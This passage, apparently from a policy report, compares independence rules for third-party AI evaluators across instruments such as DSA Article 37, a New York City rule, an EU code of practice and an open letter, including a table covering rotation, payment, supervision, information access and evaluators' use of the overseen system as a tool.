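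Both sides accept that the field lacks settled standards. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. An accountant can compare a company's figures with accepted accounting principles, but AI developers rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could prove or disprove. Independence rules can't solve that problem, though they can make an evaluator more likely to admit when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

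### How the rules compare

The rules are weakest on evaluators' use of the overseen system as a tool. Article 37, the EU code and the open letter set no limit on it. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same tools as senior staff, which at an AI developer will usually include the developer's own models. Access to these models is valuable, but without a rule on using them for grading or drafting findings, it could increase tool dependence. New York's ban on auditors who have used the tool comes closest to a limit, though its drafters probably had conflicts of interest in mind.

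In the table, "rule" means a specific requirement and "partial" means a weaker or indirect one. "Not reported" means that no such requirement appears in the accounts by the Transparency Coalition, Mascellino or Bak-Coleman. The supervision column covers supervision of the evaluator, not the developer.

| Instrument | Other services | Rotation | Payment | Supervision | Information access | Overseen system as a tool |
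|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Rule: no related services for 12 months before and after | Rule: ten years | Partial: no fees tied to the result, but the platform chooses and pays | Partial: proven expertise, no inspections | Rule: data, premises and answers | None |
| New York City rule | Partial: no role in the tool | None | Partial: no financial interest during the audit | None | None | Partial: no auditor who has used the tool |
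| EU code of practice (voluntary) | None | None | None on fees | None | Rule: free access after release | None |
| Illinois and California laws | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partial: registration in California | Partial: access terms in Illinois | Not reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partial: reports to a board committee | Not reported | Not reported |
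| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Partial: disclosure of conflicts | Not reported | Partial: no financial control by the developer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Open letter (a proposal) | Rule: no other significant business | None | Rule: no reward tied to findings | None | Rule: equal to senior staff | None; asks for the same tools as staff |
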